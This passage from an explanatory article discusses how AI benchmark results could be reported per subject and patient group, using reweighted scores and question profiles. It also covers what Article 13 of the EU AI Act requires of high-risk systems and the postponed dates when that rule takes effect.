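To calculate 87%, the man needed the accuracy for each class, which a single published score would not have given him. Gans suggests that evaluators publish the spread of results across subjects, or the worst of them, alongside the average. He also suggests reweighted scores for a few typical settings, such as consumer chat and office work:

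$$S = \sum_d w_d\, s_d$$

Here s_d is the score on subject d, and w_d is that subject's share of use in that setting. This has the same form as the man's calculation. If the developer publishes the separate scores, a user can replace each share with the probability that her own question belongs to that subject.

Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a profile of its questions, just as reports of medical trials describe the patients who took part. They have released software that sorts the questions. The man could use a profile to see how many questions about older patients the test contained, but he could learn how well the assistant answered them only if the developer also reported results for that group.

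European law will require some of this information. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which the act defines by their purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for such a system must state its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also give "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on that accuracy. "When appropriate", they must report performance for the specific groups of people the system is meant to be used on, and describe the data used to test the system.

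Patients with damaged kidneys could be such a group, and lay wording could be such a circumstance. But the article doesn't say how finely a provider must divide the results or how many cases each figure needs. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think tank's report, says useful general criteria are inherently difficult to derive for such varied systems and calls for more detailed guidance in specific areas of risk. The instructions are also addressed to deployers, the organisations and professionals who use a system, so a hospital might receive figures that its patients never see. A general-purpose assistant that a family uses at home may not count as high-risk.

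The requirement also does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that this regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

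Even complete instructions would give only the accuracy for each class, and somebody would still have to estimate the chance that a question falls in each one. A clinic could estimate it from its own records by counting how many of its patients in their eighties have damaged kidneys. The man at home would have to ask his mother's doctor.
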